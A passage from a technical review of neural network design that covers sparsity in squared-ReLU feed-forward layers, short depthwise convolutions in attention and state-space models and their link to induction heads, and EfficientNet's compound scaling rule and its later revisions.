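| Nemotron-H-8B | 8 billion | 92.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Meta's test model | 7 billion | 84 to 98%, depending on the layer | Haziza and colleagues |
| Mixed experts, squared-ReLU neurons only | 1.03 billion | 85.8% | Ge |
| Modded-NanoGPT | 162 million | 82% | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-nano | 124 million | 84.2% | Shvetsov and colleagues |

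max(x, 0)² is zero for exactly the same inputs as max(x, 0), so squaring doesn't create these zeros. In GPT-nano, plain ReLU produced more zeros (89.0%) than squared ReLU. With GELU, 89.3% of the inputs were negative, but GELU turns them into small numbers instead of zeros. In Ge's mixed experts, practically none of the SwiGLU neurons were exactly zero.

Squaring widens the gap between strong and weak neurons. If two neurons have inputs of 3 and 0.3, ReLU makes the first ten times as active as the second, and squared ReLU makes it a hundred times as active. More neurons then have outputs small enough to ignore. Zhang and colleagues measured this by dropping every neuron whose contribution to the residual stream was shorter than a threshold. They calculated the error as the length of the sum of the dropped contributions divided by the length of the layer's whole output. With 95% of neurons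 dropped, the error was 0.2 for squared ReLU and nearly twice that for ReLU and ReGLU. Benchmark performance stayed fairly stable up to an error of about 0.2, whichever function the model used.

SwiGLU models also have many negligible neurons by this measure, even though their activations aren't exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues dropped about 70% of LLaMA-2 7B's neurons for each token and lost only about 1% in benchmark performance.

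Most work on the zeros in squared-ReLU activations aims to save computation or memory. Current NVIDIA GPUs speed up multiplication by a sparse matrix only if at most two of every four neighbouring values are nonzero. Haziza and colleagues forced the activations into this pattern, which discarded about 1% of the nonzero values. Feed-forward layers ran up to 1.3 times as fast, and simulated training runs showed no loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues stored only the nonzero values during training, which cut memory per token by about 30% without changing any result.

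### Where the zeros come from

Haziza and colleagues used the sparsity but did not explain it. Shvetsov and colleagues trace it to the first steps of training. The downstream weights are still random then, so an active neuron adds a random vector to the network's output. On average this moves the output away from the target, so gradient descent reduces the neuron's activation.

A network with a single output shows the calculation. Suppose a ReLU neuron has input p = 2, the target is y = 1, and the output weight v is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. The loss is ½(vp − y)², and its slope with respect to p is

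v(vp − y) = v²p − vy

The slope is 0 for v = 0.5 and 1 for v = −0.5, so it averages 0.5. Because this average is positive, gradient descent lowers p. The target doesn't affect the average because it is multiplied by v, which averages to zero. Only the v²p term is left.

Each of the neuron's input weights changes in proportion to this slope times the input it multiplies. If those inputs come from an earlier ReLU layer, none of them is negative, so the weights tend to decrease together. The neuron's total input then becomes negative on more examples, and ReLU outputs zero for those examples. Shvetsov and colleagues call this negative weight drift. They prove that the average slope is never negative for ReLU networks at the start of training, and is positive for any active neuron. The proof holds for squared error and approximately for the usual classification loss.

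If the drift comes from the training process, it should appear even when there is nothing to learn. The team trained a five-layer network to match random inputs with random targets, and the weights drifted down with ReLU, GELU and SiLU. The first layer didn't drift, as the theory predicts, because its input is the data rather than the output of an activation function. Most of the drift happened in the first iterations, when the loss was largest. The drift also appeared in an image classifier and a speech model. MaxViT-Tiny was a partial exception, since its weights drifted down with ReLU but slightly up with GELU and SiLU.

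The proof does not cover squared ReLU, but the one-output example is easy to adapt. The average slope becomes 2v²p³, which is still positive for an active neuron but tiny when p is small. At p = 0.1 it is 0.0005, compared with 0.025 for ReLU, so training does little to push a barely active neuron further down. This could be why GPT-nano had somewhat fewer zeros with squared ReLU than with ReLU.

The weight-drift explanation applies less directly to transformers. Each feed-forward layer applies one activation function, so only the output weights multiply its nonnegative values, and Shvetsov and colleagues apply their argument to those weights. But the input weights determine which neurons are zero, and they multiply a rescaled residual vector that has both positive and negative entries. A training step still tends to lower an active neuron's input on the token that caused the step, but it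 lowers the input on other tokens only if their vectors point in a similar direction. Weight drift is therefore a well-supported explanation for simple networks and a plausible but incomplete one for language models.

### Whether the neurons are easier to interpret

A squared ReLU neuron avoids some of the difficulties of interpreting a SwiGLU neuron. It has one input vector instead of two, and it always pushes the residual stream in the same direction. Its output is often exactly zero, so a researcher explaining one token can ignore most of the layer without approximation. In Haziza and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, each layer has 16,384 neurons, and an average of about 330 to 2,600 are active per token, depending on the layer. Squaring also gives a neuron's strongest activations more weight, so the texts that activate it most, which researchers usually look at first, account for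 more of what it does.

A neuron that is rarely active can still respond to several unrelated things. Superposition works best when few features are active at once, so a sparse layer may be a good place for a network to mix them. If weight drift also pushes neurons towards zero on random data, which has no meaningful features to find, then a high share of zeros does not show that the remaining activity is meaningful.

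Some neurons are not sparse. Haziza and colleagues found some that were zero on only about 20% of tokens. Others were zero 99% of the time but stayed active for ten tokens in a row. These runs might reflect a phrase or a topic, but the team didn't look at the text. In Zhang and colleagues' models, neurons with ReLU-type functions had more distinct partners that tended to be active with them than SwiGLU neurons did. Some of what these layers represent may therefore be spread over groups of neurons.

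A neuron's output is harder to divide among earlier layers with squared ReLU than with plain ReLU. Suppose one layer contributes 2 to the neuron's input and another contributes 1. With ReLU the output is 3, and a researcher can credit 2 to the first layer and 1 to the second. With squared ReLU the output is 9. Separately, the two contributions would have produced 4 and 1. The remaining 4 comes from their interaction, so there is no unique way to divide it between the layers. SwiGLU has the same problem because it multiplies two projections of its input. Tying the two input matrices makes the neuron simpler to describe but does not remove the multiplication.

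Most of the evidence needed to weigh these points is missing. The studies of squared ReLU described here measure accuracy, speed, memory and sparsity, but none examines what individual neurons respond to or trains sparse autoencoders on the layers. Shvetsov and colleagues mention better interpretability as a possible benefit of sparsity but don't test it. Researchers could run a direct test without training new language models, because Zhang and colleagues released their four 1.3-billion-parameter models. They could label neurons in the SwiGLU, ReGLU, ReLU and squared-ReLU versions by the same method and compare how well the labels predict activity on new text. Comparing ReLU with squared ReLU would isolate the effect of squaring, and comparing ReGLU with SwiGLU would isolate the effect of the activation function inside the gate.

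## Depthwise convolutions in attention

Primer-EZ combines squared ReLU with one other change from the same search, a short convolution in every attention head. Nobody has settled why squared ReLU helps, but a plausible mechanism for the convolution comes from interpretability research. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published nearly the same change, which they had made by hand to test a theory of how attention heads work.

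### What Primer adds to a head

So and colleagues add a step after a head's query, key and value projections. Each channel (each single number in the vector) becomes a weighted sum of its values at the current position and the two before it. For the keys,

k′ₜ = w₀⊙kₜ + w₁⊙kₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙kₜ₋₂

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the weights, and every channel has its own three. If a channel has the values 3, 5 and 2 at three successive positions, and its weights are w₀ = 0.2, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.1, its new value at the last position is 0.4 + 3.5 + 0.3 = 4.2. Queries and values go through the same step with their own weights, and attention then continues as usual. The convolution never reads later positions, since they contain the tokens the model has to predict.

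In a model with 512 channels, the convolution adds 4,608 weights per layer to the 786,432 in the query, key and value matrices. With it, training ran about 6% fewer steps per second. In the 35-million-parameter models used for the search, adding only the convolution lowered perplexity from 35.44 to 34.26. The original transformer needed 1.76 times as much computation to reach the same quality.

So and colleagues also tried convolving before the projection, the usual order in a separable convolution, but this reduced the saving to a factor of 1.54. The final perplexities of the two orders (34.26 and 34.34) differ by less than the variation between runs, so the evidence for Primer's order is modest. They also tested wider depthwise convolutions and standard convolutions, in which every output channel depends on all the input channels. Neither improved results, and both sometimes made them worse.

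### Why induction heads need two layers

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, B is a good guess for what comes next when A appears again, and an induction head makes this guess. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences. At the second A, it attends to the token after the first A and raises that token's probability. The usual notation is [A][B]…[A] → [B]. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

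A single standard attention layer has trouble finding the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the text "Ada Lovelace met Ada", with each word as one token, the head at the second "Ada" should attend to "Lovelace", but the key there contains no information about the preceding word. Attending to the first "Ada" doesn't help either, because that position has no information about later tokens.

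In a model with two layers, a head in the first layer can attend from each position to the previous one and copy that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of "Lovelace" then also records that the previous token was "Ada", and a head in the second layer can use this as its key. The first head does almost nothing beyond attending to the previous token. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described testing this in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. Replacing the head's attention pattern with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance that the model lost when he removed the head.

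Primer's convolution can do the same job inside the later head. In this example, the keys use w₀ = 0, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and the queries and values are unchanged. A query scores 1 against a key for the same word and 0 against any other, and the query at the final position is "Ada".

| Position | Value | Ordinary key | Score | Shifted key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | Ada | 1 | none | 0 |
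| 2 | Lovelace | Lovelace | 0 | Ada | 1 |
| 3 | met | met | 0 | Lovelace | 0 |
| 4 | Ada | Ada | 1 | met | 0 |

The ordinary head attends to the two copies of "Ada" and can only copy "Ada". The head with shifted keys attends to "Lovelace". If training scales the score of a match up to 10, the softmax gives that position 99.99% of the weight, and the value there is the word the model should predict.

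### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads produce most of a transformer's in-context learning, meaning the improvement in its predictions as more of the text becomes available. They measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. This evidence is only correlational, and one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

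The team therefore changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough for an induction head. In head h, each key became a mixture of itself and the previous key:

kⱼ → σ(αʰ)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(αʰ))·kⱼ₋₁

Here σ is the sigmoid and αʰ is one trainable number per head. When σ(αʰ) is close to 0, the key carries only the previous token, as in the table above. If the theory was right, one-layer models with these "smeared keys" should acquire in-context learning, and deeper models might acquire it sooner. Both happened, which Olsson and colleagues rate as medium-strength evidence for the theory in small models and weak evidence in large ones, where other mechanisms could also contribute.

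The smeared key is a special case of Primer's convolution, with w₀ = σ(αʰ), w₁ = 1 − σ(αʰ) and w₂ = 0. Every channel in a head uses the same weights, and queries and values are not convolved. Published work has linked the two only indirectly, through a later design called Canon layers. One paper lists smeared keys alongside Canon layers, and the inventor of Canon layers names Primer as a forerunner. The direct comparison here is inferred from the two formulas. It explains how a small convolution on the keys could help a language model, but it does not show that trained Primer models use theirs this way.

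The formulas also suggest a use for the parts of Primer's convolution that smeared keys lack. Suppose a text mentions "New York Times" and "York Minster", and later reaches "New York". A head that matches only one word scores "Times" and "Minster" equally, because "York" precedes both. With separate weights per channel, half of a head's channels can compare the current word with the word before each candidate, while the other half compare the previous word with the word two places before the candidate. "Times" then scores 2 and "Minster" 1. This requires a convolution on the queries and one of width three on the keys. Scherlis found that the induction heads in his two-layer models do match two-word patterns, so the ability is useful to a model, though again nobody has looked for it in Primer.

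### A derivation from associative memory

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, also arrive at the shifted key, but they start by treating an attention layer as a memory that stores key-value pairs and returns a value when given a query. The useful pairs for predicting the next token are each token and its successor. An ordinary layer stores each token paired with itself, because the key and value in each pair come from the same position. Shifting the keys by one position pairs each token with its successor instead.

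They prove that one layer is then enough, using linear attention, a simpler kind of attention without the softmax. Write xₜ for the token vector at position t. The keys are xₜ₋₁, the values are xₜ, and the query is a word u that appeared earlier. The output is

y = Σₜ (xₜ₋₁·u) xₜ

If different tokens have perpendicular vectors of length one, the dot product is 1 where u was the previous token and 0 everywhere else. The sum therefore contains only the tokens that followed u. If the same token always followed u, the output points exactly in that token's direction.

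The team tested this with a single layer, 64-dimensional vectors, a convolution of width two on the keys and no feed-forward layer. With 64 pairs to remember, the model answered perfectly regardless of sequence length. With 128 pairs it made errors, because 64 dimensions have room for only 64 perpendicular directions. A layer that corrected for overlap between the keys solved the 128-pair case too. The limit in this task is therefore how many pairs the memory can hold. Softmax attention stores every key and value separately, so this limit affects it less.

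### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, developed a more general version and learned of Primer only after first releasing his paper. A Canon layer takes a vector h at each position and adds a weighted sum over four positions:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

The convolution can go in four places in a block: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the feed-forward layer; and inside the feed-forward layer, before the activation function. The version on queries, keys and values is the same as Primer's convolution, except that it adds hₜ to the output and covers one more position.

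Allen-Zhu's simplest test asks a model to copy 500 tokens, which requires recalling what followed each one. A one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers, but 16 were enough with a Canon layer or a second ordinary layer. A second layer is therefore more efficient but not strictly necessary, since a wide enough single layer can gather most of the context into one position, where the feed-forward layer can extract the answer.

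The main tests of Canon layers were harder. In one, the model reads a shuffled list of links between items and must name the item k links away from a given start, without writing down the steps. A standard transformer trained on up to eight links scored close to zero at k = 4. With Canon layers in all four places, it scored above 50% at k = 8. In another version, each link took 10 to 14 tokens, much more than the convolution can span. The standard model failed completely, while the model with Canon layers reached high accuracy at 16 links.

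Induction heads cannot account for gains of this size. A convolution that replaces a previous-token head saves at most one attention layer, and these models had up to twelve. To test whether the gain came from the first block, which might simply join pieces of words together, Allen-Zhu put Canon layers only there. This recovered a small fraction of the gain. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learned to follow one link equally fast and differed only on longer chains.

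He concludes that most of the benefit comes from using convolutions in later layers too, where they speed up learning. To follow k links, a model builds on what it learned for k − 1, but its lower layers must also keep some information that the shorter task did not need. The training signal from the harder task therefore has to reach those layers, often at earlier tokens. Attention can carry it there only after learning which tokens to attend to, while a convolution provides a direct path from the start. The experiments support the claim that the later layers matter, but they support this explanation less directly, because any theory in which every layer benefits from its neighbours' information would predict the same results.

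Other findings are also hard to explain by a learned shift of the keys alone. Convolutions with fixed random weights helped noticeably, while giving all channels the same weights could reduce performance. Canon layers outside attention did better than a Primer-style convolution inside it, at least on these artificial tasks. Adding Canon layers to models with no other information about word order raised their performance from near zero to about the level of models with a standard position encoding.

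### Results at larger scale

At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of real text, most of these differences could not be distinguished from noise, since changing only the random seed could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) therefore covers 64 larger training runs, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Sixteen of them compare a Llama-style transformer with and without Canon layers. The table gives accuracy in percent after 1 trillion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and BabiLong tests the use of facts scattered through a long text.

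| Parameters | Canon layers | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | BabiLong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | No | 62.3 | 53.2 | 42.4 |
| 3 billion | Yes | 63.8 | 56.1 | 49.4 |
| 8 billion | No | 66.9 | 60.6 | 51.3 |
| 8 billion | Yes | 67.7 | 62.4 | 55.3 |

At every size, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher 13-benchmark average than the best run without them. The 8-billion-parameter Canon model also reached the standard model's best MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens. This is the strongest evidence so far that short convolutions help ordinary transformers at a realistic scale. But the Canon models had convolutions in all four places and applied the position encoding to only a quarter of each head's channels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convolutions on queries, keys and values.

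These models did not show the long chains of reasoning seen in the artificial tasks. Allen-Zhu gave them three birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. No model, with or without Canon layers, reliably beat guessing when it had to answer without intermediate steps.

In an early version, Canon layers in all four places slowed training steps by 12 to 14%. A later version that merges them with neighbouring operations slows steps by 2 to 3%. Two very large open models have since added short convolutions to attention, so Primer's idea has begun to reach ordinary attention several years after the search. Inkling (975 billion parameters) applies them to keys and values, and Marin 535B-A23B applies them to keys. Both also convolve the outputs of their attention and feed-forward layers.

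### The same convolution in state-space models

Short convolutions were common much earlier in state-space models, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running state of fixed size. The best known is Mamba. Each of its layers projects the input, applies a depthwise convolution over four positions and then SiLU, and uses the result to update the state:

hₜ = Aₜ⊙hₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is one channel of the convolved input, Aₜ controls how much of the old state remains, and Bₜ controls where the new information goes. Aₜ and Bₜ also depend on the convolved input.

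Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for the circuit behind a name-recall task in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. A typical prompt introduces Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then has Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to somebody, and the model should answer "Lucas". They copied parts of the model's internal activity on an altered prompt into a run on the original, and measured how much worse the answer became. Layer 39 was a bottleneck, always among the layers the model needed when they allowed as few layers as possible to move information between tokens.

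In that layer, information about each name entered the state one token after the name. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have moved it there. To find out which, the researchers swapped in altered activity separately for each of the convolution's four offsets. The offset that reads one position back mattered at the token after the name, so the convolution was shifting the information. They did not know why the convolution did this.

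Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found the same pattern in a smaller Mamba model and named it the "Off-by-One" motif. They also found that Mamba's induction circuit has much the same structure as a transformer's. Individual neurons in the two architectures showed almost no similarity, but features extracted with sparse autoencoders matched much more closely. The best-matching features had an average correlation of 0.74, close to the 0.76 between two transformers that differed only in their random seed.

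*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tested what the convolution is for. They trained small models on sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 … C", where the answer is 3. Mamba gave the right answer a probability of up to 90%. It still learned the task with a convolution of width three or two, but failed with no convolution or with width one, which covers only the current token. The model needed access to the previous token, as the shifted-key example predicts.

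Mamba can carry out both steps of induction within one layer, so at first it did not seem to use induction. Arora and colleagues corrupted the key in the prompt ("C" in the example), then restored the original activity at one position at a time, between the first and second layers. In a transformer, restoring activity at the position of the value (3) repaired the answer, which means the model had stored the pair there. In Mamba, this worked almost only at the final position, as if the first layer had looked up the answer in a single step. Inside that layer, in nine of the ten models that had learned the task, the convolution had carried information about the key to the token after the value, and the state update then retrieved the answer.

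This suggests an answer to Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's question. Mamba writes to its state by multiplying Bₜ and xₜ, which both come from the convolved input at one position. It can store two neighbouring tokens as a pair only if that input contains both, and the convolution can combine them only at the second token or shortly after it. This explanation fits imperfectly, since a name and the comma after it are not an obvious pair to store.

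Models can also learn recall without a convolution. Arora and colleagues built a second task in which related tokens form a tree and can be any distance apart. On this task, Mamba without a convolution still gave the right answer a probability of 93%, and it learned a two-layer induction mechanism like a transformer's. A convolution is also not sufficient for recall, since Hyena has one and did poorly on the simpler task.

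In Allen-Zhu's experiments, removing the convolution from Mamba2, Mamba's successor, reduced its performance to that of gated linear attention, a much simpler design. In the large runs, gated linear attention with Canon layers had an average score on the 13 benchmarks within 0.3 points of that of Gated DeltaNet, the more elaborate layer used in Qwen3.5. Some of the performance that researchers had credited to sophisticated state updates may therefore have come from mixing neighbouring tokens.

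### What changes for circuit analysis

A previous-token head shows up as a clear stripe in a plot of attention weights, but researchers have to know to look for a convolution that does the same work. With the convolution, the plot shows only the second half of the mechanism, and an experiment that intervenes only between layers can miss the first half, as Arora and colleagues' initial test did. Position labels also become less reliable, because information about a name may be stored at the comma after it.

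The convolution is easy to read because it has only three or four fixed weights per channel. Primer's version is also linear, so researchers can still multiply weight matrices together to see what a head compares. The score between a convolved query and a convolved key expands into nine terms, one for each pairing of three query offsets with three key offsets. Leaving position encodings aside, each term has its own fixed matrix, and the one that pairs the current token with the token before the key is the induction term. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet apply SiLU after the convolution, so the expansion is no longer exact. In Allen-Zhu's transformers, adding an activation function at that point brought no noticeable benefit, so the linear version, which is easier to analyse, performed about as well there.

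## EfficientNet's scaling rule

Primer's search produced two small operations that developers could add to other models, whereas the main legacy of Google's EfficientNet is a rule for enlarging networks. Automated search found only the smallest EfficientNet. People wrote the rule and chose its three constants by testing a small grid of values.

### The searched network

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, wanted a network that was accurate but needed little computation. Their search gave each candidate m the score

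accuracy(m) × (operations(m) / 400 million)^(−0.07)

where operations are the multiply-and-add steps needed to classify one image. Doubling a candidate's operations multiplies its score by about 0.95. A candidate with 75% accuracy would therefore tie with one that used twice the computation and reached 78.7%.

The search produced EfficientNet-B0, which has 5.3 million parameters, uses 390 million operations and correctly classifies 77.1% of ImageNet's validation images. Little of its design was new. Tan and Le reused the search space of MnasNet, an earlier phone network also found by search, and acknowledge that the two networks are similar. Humans had designed the main building block, as well as a part Tan and Le added to rescale each channel. They also trained the network with SiLU.

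### The rule and one step of it

People can enlarge an image network by adding layers (depth), adding channels to each layer (width) or feeding in larger images (resolution). Tan and Le argued that these choices depend on one another. A larger image needs more layers, so that later neurons still see as much of the scene, and more channels to capture the finer detail. Their rule, compound scaling, therefore enlarges all three together:

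depth × α^φ, width × β^φ, resolution × γ^φ, with α·β²·γ² ≈ 2

The user picks φ to fit the available computation. The constraint on α, β and γ comes from counting operations. At each position in an image, a convolution computes w output channels from w input channels, which takes a number of operations proportional to w². An image with sides of r pixels has r² positions, and the network has d layers, so the total is proportional to d·w²·r². Raising φ by 1 multiplies this total by α·β²·γ², which is set to about 2 so that each step roughly doubles the computation.

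Tan and Le set φ to 1, searched a small grid around B0, and found α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. The table applies one step to B0's input image and to its longest stage, a stage being a run of similar layers.

| Dimension | B0 | Factor | After one step | Operations multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the stage | 4 | 1.2 | 4.8, rounded to 5 | 1.20 |
| Channels in the stage | 192 | 1.1 | 211 | 1.21 |
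| Side of the input image, in pixels | 224 | 1.15 | 258 | 1.32 |

Before rounding, each scaling step multiplies the number of operations by 1.2 × 1.21 × 1.32, or about 1.92. Seven steps multiply it by 96 and enlarge the image to 596 pixels per side. This is close to EfficientNet-B7, the largest network in the paper, which uses 95 times B0's operations and 600-pixel images. B7 reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet with 66 million parameters, matching the accuracy of a network with 557 million.

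Tan and Le kept the constants from B0 for every larger network. They acknowledged that a new grid search around a large network could give better results, but it would have taken too much computation.

### Scaling one dimension or three

B7's accuracy depends on the searched network, the scaling rule and the training settings. To isolate the rule's effect, Tan and Le enlarged B0 in four ways, each with about the same amount of computation.

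| Network | Operations (billions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| B0 | 0.4 | 77.3% |
| Depth × 4 | 1.8 | 79.0% |
| Width × 2 | 1.8 | 78.9% |
| Resolution × 2 | 1.9 | 79.1% |
| Depth × 1.4, width × 1.2, resolution × 1.3 | 1.8 | 81.1% |

Scaling all three dimensions gained 3.8 points over B0, about twice the gain from scaling the best single dimension. The rule also beat the best single dimension on networks designed by people, by smaller margins of 1.4 and 0.6 points on two versions of MobileNet and 0.7 on ResNet-50. Its benefit therefore doesn't depend on starting from a searched network. But the comparison tested the rule only against scaling one dimension, not against other mixtures of the three, so it gives little evidence about whether these constants are the right ones.

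To explain the result, Tan and Le used class activation maps, which show the parts of an image that raise the score of a given class. The network's last layer computes this score as a weighted sum of its channels, averaged over the image. The map shows the same weighted sum at each position, before averaging. On randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, the maps for the network scaled in all three dimensions tended to highlight more relevant regions and more detail of the objects. The maps for the other networks missed details or whole objects.

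This explanation is weak. Tan and Le judged the maps by eye and reported no measurement over many images. The network with the better maps was also the most accurate, so the maps may only reflect its higher accuracy. Some of the extra detail could also come from a finer grid, since enlarging each side of the image by a factor of 1.3 changes the grid in B0's last channels from 7 × 7 to about 9 × 9. The finer grid can't explain all of the improvement, because doubling the resolution alone makes the grid finer still without improving the maps as much. A stronger test would compare networks of equal accuracy and measure how well their maps overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Even then, the maps would not explain why depth should grow by a factor of 1.2 and width by 1.1.

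### What later work kept and corrected

In *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (2021), Dollár, Singh and Girshick of Facebook AI Research tested the constants. They noticed that the published values are close to an equal split, in which depth, width and resolution each account for the same share of the extra computation (factors of 1.26 for depth and 1.12 each for width and resolution). Scaling B0 by an equal split gave nearly the same accuracy and speed as the original rule, so the grid search had added little.

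They also found that counting operations was a poor way to predict speed. Modern chips often spend more time moving numbers to and from memory than multiplying them. Across enlarged versions of the same network, running time correlated at 0.99 or higher with the number of values the convolutions output. For versions of B0, its correlation with operations was only 0.81. This favours scaling width, because a layer's operations grow with the square of its width, while its outputs grow only in proportion to width. If operations grow 16-fold, outputs grow 4-fold when only width is scaled, 16-fold when only depth or only resolution is scaled, and about 10-fold when the increase is split equally among all three.

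Dollár and colleagues therefore put 80% of the growth into width, which produces only about 5 times as many outputs in the same example. B0 enlarged this way to about 4 billion operations had an error of 17.7% and took 11 minutes per pass through ImageNet. The original EfficientNet-B4, with slightly more operations, had an error of 17.4% and took 19 minutes. The mixtures they tried differed a lot in speed but were about equally accurate, and all were clearly more accurate than scaling width alone. This is good evidence for the central idea of compound scaling, that several dimensions should grow together.

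Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, questioned how much of EfficientNet's lead came from its design. Updating only the training of ResNet-200, an older human-designed network, raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%. Two common changes to the architecture then raised it to 83.4%. An enlarged version matched EfficientNet-B6 at 84.0%. This version had 3.8 times as many parameters as B6 and needed 1.8 times as many operations, but it trained 2.7 times as fast on TPUs and used less than half the memory.

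Bello and colleagues also found that the best way to scale depends on how long the network trains. With 10 passes through the data, adding width worked best, but with 350 passes, adding depth was much better because the wider networks overfitted. A scaling rule fitted in one setting can therefore fail in another. Increasing image size beyond about 320 pixels brought diminishing returns, and B7 uses 600. When they reduced the image sizes of EfficientNets without changing depth or width, the networks offered a better trade-off between speed and accuracy. The original search may have contributed to this problem because it found B0 at a fixed image size. If that size was wrong for the budget, the constants fitted around B0 were wrong too.

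Tan and Le (2021) revised their own rule in *EfficientNetV2*, writing that "equally scaling up every stage is sub-optimal". They added more layers to the later stages than to the earlier ones and capped images at 480 pixels. They also ran a new search that optimized for training speed as well as accuracy. With the same training method, EfficientNetV2-M reached 85.1% accuracy after 13 hours of training, and EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.0% after 54. This comparison combines the new search with the new scaling, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

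It is also unclear which stages should grow fastest. Dollár and colleagues found that directly optimised networks had fewer blocks in the last stage than uniformly scaled ones, while EfficientNetV2 puts its extra layers in late stages. The two teams had different goals and networks, and they agree only that growing every stage equally is not the best choice.

*ScaleNet* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2022) automated part of the work that people had done in EfficientNet. The best small network isn't necessarily the best one to enlarge, so the team searched for the base network and its scaling factors together. Their second-smallest network reached 79.9% accuracy with 0.80 billion operations, while EfficientNet-B1 reached 78.8% with 0.70 billion. People still chose the formulas that extend the factors to larger sizes.

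### From compound scaling to image encoders

The idea of scaling several dimensions together influenced the design of vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Neither B0 nor the three constants became part of transformers. In *Getting ViT in Shape*, Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023) say that their work "draws inspiration" from compound scaling. They optimised depth, the width of the residual stream and the number of neurons in each feed-forward layer, and left the patch size fixed.

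EfficientNet's rule multiplies each dimension by a constant found for one doubling of computation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead estimated a separate growth rate for each dimension x from many training runs. They modelled the error after training with total computation t as

error = A·x^(−a) + (B·x^b + C)·t^(−c) + E

The first term falls as x grows, because a larger network can fit more. The second rises with x, because a larger network trains on fewer examples for the same computation. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero shows that the best x is proportional to t^s, where s = c/(a + b). The estimates of s were 0.6 for the feed-forward neurons, 0.45 for depth and 0.22 for width. The procedure took 115 training runs, and people chose the grid of values and the formula.

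SoViT-400m, designed using these rates, has 27 layers, a residual stream of 1,152 numbers and 428 million parameters. After fine-tuning, it reached 90.3% on ImageNet. ViT-g, with about a billion parameters and the same amount of pre-training computation, reached 90.2% and needed more than twice as many operations per image. The best shape seems to depend partly on the task, because SoViT-400m did less well at labelling every pixel of a scene, where it scored 43.7, against 44.8 for ViT-g and 43.5 for a much smaller model.

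Many models that read both images and text now use this shape, through the so400m size of the image encoder SigLIP or its successor, SigLIP 2. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) lists that encoder at 428 million parameters, and *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) gives its output width as 1,152, both matching SoViT-400m. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the SigLIP 2 version to encode images for Qwen3 language models. One version came third among at least 29 combinations of encoder and language model in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

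These models don't follow EfficientNet's rule of enlarging the network along with the image resolution. *20/20 Vision Language Models* describes cutting a large image into up to 12 tiles and running the same encoder on each, so a larger image produces more tokens but uses the same network.

Some newer models have no separate image encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measures how much seeing an image helps two Gemma 4 models predict the accompanying text. The model with an encoder gained 0.20 nats more than the one without (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). But the two have different language models, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference.

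### Language models took a separate route

Scaling laws for language models developed separately from EfficientNet. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes and shapes and found that loss depends strongly on the number of parameters and only weakly on their arrangement. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. They contrast the weak effect of shape in language models with EfficientNet's rule.

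In their fit, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, so a 3% difference in loss is equivalent to almost 50% more parameters. Getting the shape roughly right can therefore still be worthwhile, even if the loss depends on it only weakly and a wide range of shapes works.

The table converts each published rule into a common form, the factor by which width should grow when depth doubles.

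| Source | Networks | Width grows by |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and Le, *EfficientNet* | Convolutional image classifiers | 1.4 |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Vision transformers | 1.4 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Language models, up to 1.5 billion parameters | about 2 |
| Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* | Language models, up to 50 million parameters | 1.5 |
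| Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion* | Language models, up to 7 billion parameters | about 7 |

The two image rules agree closely, but this may be a coincidence, since one concerns computation per image and the other concerns total training computation. The language results disagree widely. When many shapes give nearly the same loss, small differences in training can shift the estimated best shape considerably. Still, Fahim and Karim found that a 64-layer model with 6.4 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.9 billion, so extra depth can increase the loss at that size.

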